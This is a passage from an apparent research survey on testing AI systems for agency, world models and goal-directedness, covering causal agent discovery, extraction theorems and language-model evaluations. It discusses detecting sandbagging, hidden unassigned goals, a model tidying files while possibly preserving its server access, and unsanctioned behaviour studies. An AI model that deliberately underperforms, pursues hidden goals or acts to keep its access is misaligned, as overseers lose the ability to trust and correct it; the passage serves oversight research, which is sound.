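Trained networks are not perfect optimisers, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The algorithm will still find every real decision, though it may also report false ones, if some weaker conditions hold. The model must include a variable for the agent's utility or for some step on the way to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The tester must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

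The first of the five assumptions fails in some realistic cases. When a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. In another example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the utilities of both. The first agent could still gain by adopting a policy that the second takes into account, which is how threats and promises work. But the algorithm labels the first agent's choice a chance variable and so misses that agent. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

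### A recommender that seemed safe

Some researchers worry that content recommenders push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so yield more clicks. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks. Their causal graph had no path from the user's changed opinions to the system's utility, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

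Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, asked where the user model came from. In practice, designers often train such models on past clicks, which reflect how people react to recommendations. If people started reacting differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the policy that maximises them. The mechanised model therefore has a path from how people's opinions change to the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

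The original graph could not show this path because it contained only ordinary variables. Everitt and colleagues probably intended a different way of predicting clicks that would avoid the problem, but both versions have the same graph. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of safety analysis is reliable only if the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of other mechanisms.

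### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat or a frozen reinforcement learning policy generally won't adapt on its own when its effects change, so Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with the process that created it. They consider this an insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

Discussing Kenton and colleagues' summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Everitt applied the idea to the human spinal reflex, which would differ if humans had evolved in a different world. He suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, as people do.

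Testing a network together with its training process is of limited use to someone deciding whether to deploy the network. Almost any reinforcement learning system learns a different policy when retrained in a changed environment, so the test hardly distinguishes between such systems. It can also identify the wrong goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, if a tester moves and repaints the doors and then retrains the agent, the agent will learn to go to the doors, so the test will label reaching doors as the utility. But the network being considered for deployment was trained only with red doors and may be seeking red things.

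She could instead leave the weights alone and change only the effects of the network's actions. But then she has to decide what counts as adapting. Suppose the mouse is a network with fixed weights and a gauge that shows how slippery the ice is, and it has learned to choose left when the reading is high. It acts differently when the ice changes, but its rule for turning readings into actions stays the same. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether such a policy is adaptive depends on whether any change in output counts or only a change in the rule.

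MacDermott and colleagues raise a related objection. The same mouse, which sees where the cheese is, can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. A safety tester can partly avoid this problem by checking how many kinds of change the frozen network copes with, especially changes that never occurred in training. A rule tied to one gauge will soon fail. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that coping with a wide enough range of changes requires a causal model of the environment.

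### Networks that learn from their context

A deployed language model usually has frozen weights too, but it can learn from its context window, the text it can process at once. When the model works as an agent, this text includes its earlier actions and their results.

An example in Kenton and colleagues' appendix suggests how to treat such a system. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Its second choice depends on what it chose and received in the first round, so if the payouts change, its later choices change too. Averaging over the first round leaves a direct arrow in the causal graph from the payout mechanism to the algorithm's policy. The same derivation should work when the record of earlier rounds is held in a context window, so a language model with frozen weights could count as an agent even if the analysis leaves out its training process.

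The causal test is practical for deployed models. Suppose a tester suspects that a model assigned to tidy files on a server is also trying to keep its access to that server. There are two ways to tidy the files, and only one preserves the model's access. She swaps which method preserves access, keeps the quality of the tidying the same, and lets the model see the results over several attempts. If the model switches methods, the effect on its access probably influenced its choice. As a control, she also makes access independent of the method and checks that the preference disappears, in case the model is just imitating a pattern in the text.

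The separation between what a system can and can't learn about is less clear for language models. The method assumes that policies stay fixed within a trial and adapt only between trials. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov objected that people and other agents capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event. A language model might notice a change halfway through a task and respond immediately, so the tester would have to divide the task into much shorter trials.

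A model may also fail to adapt because it never gathers evidence of the change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tracked how language model agents gather information over a series of tasks. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, agents that learned through their context increasingly submitted an answer without first querying the database. The tester should therefore confirm that the model has registered the new effects before treating a negative result as evidence of indifference.

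### Choosing variables and paying for experiments

The algorithms start from a list of variables that someone has to choose by hand. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the tester knows how to measure and change, and making sure that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. The choice affects which variables the algorithms label as decisions and utilities. In one of their examples, a designer's blueprint for a thermometer determines how the thermometer turns out and whether it reads correctly. With all three variables in the model, the algorithms label the blueprint a decision and a correct reading the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if she leaves out the reading.

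All three models of the thermometer correctly predict what would happen under the changes they can represent. They lead to different labels because they describe different parts of the same process. Abel and colleagues conclude from cases like this that any verdict about agency depends on arbitrary choices, which seems too strong for the thermometer. The example does show how a tester could mistake a means for an end. If she left the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its utility.

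In the Alignment Forum discussion, Ryan Carey raised the more basic objection that a tester must already know which part of a physical system is the policy, and which parts represent the policy's influence on the world, before applying the definition to it. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

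The algorithm also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a score. The post about Mr Jones suggests grading adaptation by measures such as how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle.

The amount of testing required is a bigger obstacle, especially for someone who wants to show that a system is not an agent. Zac Kenton estimated in the same discussion that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, the algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the other variables. The first combination might reveal an arrow, but the algorithm has to try them all to establish that there is none, and ten other yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations. Each combination takes many trials, or a full training run if the system adapts only through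 training. Everitt replied that the work's main value is conceptual and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", which is a reasonable defence of the definition but doesn't help anyone who needs a test result.

### Agents made of parts

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) revises the method to deal with a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues left open. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The discovery algorithm finds two agents, an actor that seeks high predictions and a critic that seeks accurate ones. The system as a whole clearly seeks the reward itself, even though neither of these agents does.

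Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler model with a single reward-seeking agent was also accurate, but did not prove it. Jørgensen and colleagues count a simpler model as valid if it makes the same predictions as the detailed one under corresponding interventions, and they prove that the single-agent model meets this criterion. So a tester can choose how much detail to include, as long as the simpler model meets the criterion.

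*Discovering Agents* defines an agent relative to a particular utility function and standard of rationality, such as always choosing a best response. Every policy is a best response under a constant utility function, so the paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. This requirement is still weak, because the riverbed would again count as a non-trivial agent under a constant utility function.

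They also use prediction to measure how far a group behaves as one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels, and the experimenters changed the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, modelling each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with an error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 when assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the agent model's error was 5.077, higher than the 4.645 from assuming no change. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, this method measures agency by degree, and unlike MEG, it tests predictions about what happens after an intervention.

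Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if the mechanisms of a system's parts never respond to anything, the whole can't be a non-trivial agent in a valid simpler model. This holds as long as the simpler model doesn't merge inputs that the parts treat differently and the tester can bring about all of the simpler model's settings. The first condition matters because a fixed network that brakes on ice but not on dry roads would seem to change its policy if the model recorded only "road" and ice became more common. The result could apply to a frozen network with no memory, but such a network could still consistently steer towards a harmful outcome. The result doesn't cover a language model that changes its policy in response to text in its context window.

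## Recovering a world model from a policy's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope with many changes to it. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as labelling an image. It uses an algorithm that mixes changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the mixtures at which the best decision switches. These switching points reveal which variables cause which, and how strongly.

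In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to systems that act on their environment and receive new goals instead of new surroundings. They proved that if a policy achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. They also gave a procedure for extracting the model from the actions the policy chooses when given different goals, without access to its weights or activations.

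### Goals, depth and failure

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The system always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. For each action in each state, every possible next state has a fixed probability, called the transition probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

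A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and the history so far as input and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal combines these into a sequence and can allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

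The failure rate δ compares the policy with the best possible one. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, a policy with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 48% of the time. Suppose this holds for every goal of depth up to n. Then for a transition with true probability p, the extracted estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error bound tightens as the policy becomes more competent or handles deeper goals, and enough depth can compensate for a high failure rate. If p is 0.75 and the policy succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.43 at depth 21 and at most 0.043 at depth 2,001. For a policy that rarely fails, the error shrinks faster with depth, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

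The error bound is weak for rare transitions. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and depth 21, the permitted error is 0.011, eleven times the probability. A policy can therefore be quite competent without having learned that a rare transition is possible.

### Betting on the ice

The mouse on ice from the causal test can illustrate the procedure. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose. Suppose its policy accepts goals, and a tester who doesn't know this probability wants to infer it from the mouse's choices.

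She offers the mouse a composite goal with two alternatives. It can open by moving left, then return to the middle and choose right ten times, ending up on the right at most k times. Or it can open by moving right, then make the same ten tries, ending up on the right more than k times. The opening move doesn't count as a try. Since the mouse can't influence how the tries turn out, it can improve its chances only by opening with the move for the alternative that is more likely to succeed.

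| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | right |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | right |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | left |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | left |

As the tester raises k, an optimal mouse switches from right to left at k = 8. The tester subtracts a half from 8 and divides by the number of tries to get an estimate of 7.5/10 = 0.75. The estimate equals the true value only by luck, because with ten tries the possible estimates are 0.1 apart.

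A mouse with δ = 0.2 may choose the worse bet if its chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's. Only k = 7 meets this condition, because the two chances are nearly equal there, so the mouse might switch one step early and the tester would estimate 0.65. Both estimates are well within the theorem's error bound, which is 0.15 for ten tries (a goal of depth 21).

The tester needs to see only the opening move, not the ten tries. She recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

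### Experiments with known environments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure, which pits a run of successes against a run of failures, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and the researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors in the extracted probabilities included these:

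| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agent had more experience. An agent with 10,000 steps has tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If each pair has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities by counting would leave an average error of about 0.032. So the extraction probably recovered the agent's own world model almost exactly, and most of the remaining error was already in that model.

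All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway because their average failure rate was low. But the researchers had built an explicit world model into these agents, which used it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, not that ordinary training produces one.

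Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that question in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They trained agents that had no built-in world model but learned Q-values, which estimate the future reward each action will bring for a given goal. An action's Q-value should equal the expected reward at the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Someone who knows the Q-values, policies and rewards can therefore infer where each action leads.

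In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, the agent trained on four goals, all about the position of its fingertip. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did almost as well as possible at reaching target speeds, which had never been a goal for the original agent. However, the method needs the agent's Q-values, not just its choices.

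### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Suppose a policy is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these squares after your next move". For each set of squares, it only has to pick the move most likely to reach one of them. If the mouse chooses right to reach the right-hand square, then right must be at least as likely to get it there as left. But we can't tell from this choice whether the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.02 and 0.01.

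The moves could also all have the same effects, and Richens and colleagues base their proof on this case. Every policy is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever those effects are, so no procedure can use a one-step policy to narrow down a given transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Longer goals avoid the problem because, when a transition is attempted repeatedly, the best choice can depend on the size of its probability. For example, betting that the transition will happen more than seven times in ten attempts is a good bet if its probability is 0.75 but a bad one if it is 0.6.

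A one-step optimiser may still have a world model. It could run a detailed simulation to choose its next move, but its choices would not prove that it had.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the policy never randomises. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose its opening bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, so it achieves a failure rate of 0.5 while knowing nothing about the ice. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomising policies with failure rates below 0.5, but the guarantee is weaker. For the mouse with ten tries and δ = 0.2, the largest permitted error rises from 0.15 to 0.36.

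Cifuentes also covers environments where the policy doesn't see the true state. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. A mouse that wanders blindly will eventually have chosen to go right from the middle square ten times without knowing it, so again only the opening bet matters. But this works only because the goals refer to the true squares. If they referred to what the mouse can see, and all squares looked alike to it, the mouse could be optimal without knowing anything about the ice. Cifuentes adds that penalising delay might also make the result false.

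*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals about observations and requires a low failure rate only on average. In this setting, good performance doesn't generally reveal the transition probabilities. An even bet shows only whether the system treats an event as more likely than not, so the tester has to offer bets on the event against lotteries with different odds to estimate the probability implied by the system's choices.

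Two histories can end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear favourite. A system whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories will bet the same way after both, and so will bet badly after at least one. Nayebi concludes that a system that rarely makes such mistakes must distinguish the histories in its memory, although this applies only to distinctions that the bets test.

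### A world model without a goal or a plan

The theorem lets researchers infer from behaviour alone that a policy carries certain information, but nothing more about its internals. A table listing the best opening bet for every goal, like the enormous table of moves in the imaginary chess machine, would pass the extraction test perfectly, since anyone could work out the ice's 0.75 from the entries around k = 8. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the system uses the model for anything, such as planning. To find that out, researchers have to examine and change the network's activations, as they have done with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

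Unlike a probe, which may compute the answer itself, the extraction procedure has no trained part, and its only input is the policy.

But the procedure can't discover a goal, because the tester supplies the goals. Suppose the mouse secretly prefers being on the right to winning its bets. It will open by moving right whatever the value of k, and the procedure will return an estimate of 0.95. The hidden goal would then look like a false belief about the ice. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that the mouse is competent at the goals it receives, but a tester looking for hidden goals can't assume that. She can't easily check the assumption by measuring the mouse's failure rate either, because she would need to know how well the best possible policy does, and that depends on the probabilities she is trying to extract.

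Even a perfectly accurate world model would give little evidence of the system's goals. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach positions and another to reach speeds in MountainCar, a task about driving up a hill. The world models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. A pure predictor, such as the proposed Scientist AI, is meant to have a good world model and no goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides an agent's behaviour, but even under this assumption, past behaviour only sets bounds on what the agent will do in a new environment.

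A failed extraction is weak evidence that a system has no world model, since the system may know how its environment works but plan badly. The theorem better supports the reverse inference, that a system with no accurate model of an environment can't be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks there.

That still leaves out systems that are good at only one thing. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments involving chance, the Q-values for a single goal don't determine the transition probabilities, even when combined across every policy and discount factor. So a policy that reliably reaches one fixed outcome may not contain a recoverable world model.

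## Goal-directedness tests on language models

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time gets the same MEG score whether it has a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese. The same problem arises with language models. In one run from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a model had to divide three blocks, 8.9, 8.2 and 5.1 cm tall, into two towers so that the lower tower was as tall as possible. The model worked out that the tallest block should stand alone. It then stacked that block on the 8.2 cm one and left the shortest by itself, which is the worst of the three possible arrangements. During the run, the environment had replaced some of the model's actions with random ones. The result alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to carry out its plan in those conditions or could have done so with more care.

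### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, who ran this test, separate the two explanations by measuring a model's abilities on their own. They define goal-directedness as the model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a goal it has been given, and they score it as

GD = ( E[R] − E[R₀] ) / ( E[R*] − E[R₀] )

Here R is the model's result on the task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, R* is the best result a system with the model's abilities could get, and E is the average. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can do badly on a task and still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

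To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues use tasks that divide into subtasks, and test each subtask separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
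| Plan and Execute | Do the same and then build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

There are three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height, but the model can take any number of measurements. In the last two tasks, each action has a 20% chance of being swapped for a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

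For Information Gathering, a simulation estimates E[R*]. Each repetition takes the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate a height and adds them to the true heights of the blocks. It then picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records the true height of the tower they make. The estimate is the average over 10,000 repetitions.

### A worked example

If the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall, the possible two-block towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm. One model averages nine measurements when it only has to estimate one block's height, but measures each block once when it has to build a tower.

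| How the model picks two blocks | Average height of the tower |
|---|---|
| At random | 16.00 cm |
| One measurement of each block | 16.78 cm |
| Nine measurements of each block | 17.00 cm |

With one measurement per block, the model leaves out the wrong block about 19% of the time. Its score is (16.78 − 16.00) / (17.00 − 16.00) = 0.78. The model can score this high with a ninth of the measuring it is capable of because the score reflects how much performance it loses, and the first measurement of each block brings most of the benefit.

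If the same model had also taken only one measurement in the subtask, the estimate of its best result would have dropped to 16.78 cm and its score would have risen to 1. So the method can't detect a model that makes equally little effort on subtasks and full tasks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge assuming that short subtasks take less goal-directedness than long tasks. They also assume that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Judging by their logs, it nearly always did, though in three of the four tasks they had to hint in the prompt that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

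### Results for eight models from 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. Each model did every task 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

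Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to score slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the margin was too small to be certain. In a short forum post, *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Most other models were clearly below full goal-directedness on at least some tasks.

The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It went ahead without them and built suboptimal towers.

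A low score could also arise because language models tend to do worse as their input text gets longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally still did better than on the full task, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Length therefore explains at most part of the shortfall.

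The scores also differ from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so they got lower scores on that task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on it, but about as many as their subtask results predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model, at least in block-stacking tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard, who are sceptical of behavioural measures in general, accept that this approach could in theory separate having a goal from being able to reach it.

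Prompts had a moderate effect. On Information Gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told in the system prompt to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed well below what its measured abilities would allow.

Kwa objects that the test is mostly saturated, meaning that the best models already score too close to the maximum for it to show whether later ones are more goal-directed. He thinks it could still help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. But it would detect this only if the model held back more on the full task than on the subtasks. The eight scores are for models that have since been superseded, and the 2026 studies of goals in language models address other questions and don't repeat the block tasks on newer systems.

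### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, compares the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with those on a shortest path through a square grid. The model received a text map showing the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open grid to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

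The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. It also fell as distance from the goal increased, but once the researchers accounted for grid size and wall density, distance mattered only on the larger grids.

These figures don't show whether the model failed for lack of ability or lack of effort, so Arghal and colleagues varied the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as moving right whenever it could.

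Other grids included keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

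Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may be part of the cause, since it included a fairly long explanation that the model must fetch a key before it can open a door.

The researchers let the model see the whole grid because it did badly when fog hid most of the squares. In the fog, it backtracked for no reason and walked into dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes. A tester who scored either model only on whether it reached the goal in the fog could easily mistake poor exploration for a lack of goal-directedness.

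### Reading the model's map

A model that misjudges where the goal is may move the wrong way while still trying to reach it. To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before and after it reasoned about a move. They trained probes to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

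A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% on the same grids. The neural network probe labelled the goal's true square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label, and it was poor at locating walls. The square to which it assigned the highest probability was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

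A non-linear probe can do some computation of its own, but it can't work out where a goal is from activations that contain no information about it. The activations therefore do contain a blurred map. To see whether the model's moves fitted this map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best move on the map that the probe had decoded before the model reasoned:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
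|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the agreement must be chance. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half the mistakes would be correct even on an arbitrary map. In a maze with one route, about a quarter would be. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every density but one, so the probe probably missed some of the model's information about the grid.

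The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% after. The researchers also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to fill in later ones. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. It was better at predicting all of the next five moves with the earlier activations, but even then it succeeded only 7.3% of the time.

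Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but this is a lenient comparison because short routes often contain straight stretches that are easy to guess. As a control, Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the decoder. The largest decoder did not consistently do best, which suggests that the decoders were reading the moves from the activations rather than solving the grid themselves. The results are good evidence that the model represents its next move and weaker evidence that it represents a longer plan.

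Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, using pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in their best moves. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer always changed it, but doing this for all the text describing the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the map that the probes found.

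### An earlier attempt with classifiers

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They used classifiers to separate policies optimised for random rewards, preferably sparse ones, from less goal-directed policies. If the examples are split evenly between the two kinds and a classifier gives a probability p that a policy is of the more goal-directed kind, the policy's score is p / (1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4.

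Xu and Rivera also applied their classifier for LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, to a model trained on human preferences between whole answers. The classifier labelled this model as sparsely trained, like the copies that had learned from one token per text, with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera had expected this label because preference training gives one signal per text, but they call the result tentative.

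Xu and Rivera's tests on a simulated taxi, which has to collect and deliver a passenger, are less encouraging. They changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Adding an explicit search through possible moves didn't raise the rating either. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stayed where it was. A classifier can separate its training examples well using a feature that has little to do with goals, and this error is hard to catch without a system whose goal-directedness is already known.

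### Moving a goal from one program to another

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found an internal representation that affects a model's behavior. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs with two to four steps, all listed in the prompt, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They then looked for attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose outputs encoded the next step.

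They found 122 such heads. To test what these heads encode, they copied the heads' outputs into a second run of the same model, which received no other information about the program, and had it describe the operation in words. The description matched the upcoming operation about 60% of the time when the outputs came from the end of the previous line, and over 90% when they came from the indentation at the start of the new line, before the model had written any code on that line. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The heads must therefore encode the operation, not just the next few characters. However, another language model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it gave credit for partial matches.

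The goal also affects the code by routes other than these heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped all 122 from reading the task, the model could still carry out most steps, and its performance dropped sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. They also argue that the model repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying a goal forward from word to word. A goal that isn't written down would have to be stored some other way, so a method that finds written goals may miss it. However, the researchers report that they also got informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions from the same heads.

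### Assigned and unassigned goals

An assigned goal is one that a user or developer gives the model, usually in the prompt. An unassigned goal is any other goal the model pursues, such as one it acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues measure only the pursuit of assigned goals, so a low score on their test doesn't show that a model lacks unassigned goals. An unassigned goal may even cause the low score. They point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring each block nine times. The model in the worked example could be fully committed to finishing quickly. A high score doesn't rule out an unassigned goal either, because that goal may give the model no reason to build bad towers.

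Effort also depends on how the request is worded. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short statements to a wide range of tasks for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling the models that a task was meaningless or futile consistently made their answers shorter and lowered the quality ratings that another language model gave them. Threats, encouragement and promises of money helped some models but not others. A score from one prompt therefore estimates how hard the model tries under that prompt, and a tester would need to vary the wording before treating the score as a property of the model.

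Letting a model choose its own goal comes a little closer to testing for goals that nobody assigned. In one experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time while practising but only 25% of the time when later tested on goals of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% on that test. But the experimenters still set the task, so repeatedly choosing the same goal could reflect a poor learning strategy as easily as a preference.

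A more direct approach is to look for unsanctioned behaviour and test what makes it more common. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 environments. It varied six strategic factors, which should matter to a system pursuing its own goal, and six non-strategic ones. The two groups explained unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. Strategic factors did not have more influence on more capable models, though there was some evidence that these models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. A single unsanctioned act is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal, because incidental features of the situation may explain it just as well.

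## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside a chess network

A good chess move often isn't enough to show how a program chose it, and the same is true of a language model's misbehaviour. A program that sacrifices a knight to force checkmate may have worked out the checkmate in advance, or may have learned that knight sacrifices near an exposed king tend to succeed. The difference is easier to investigate in chess than in language because researchers can compute the best line of play and look for it inside the network.

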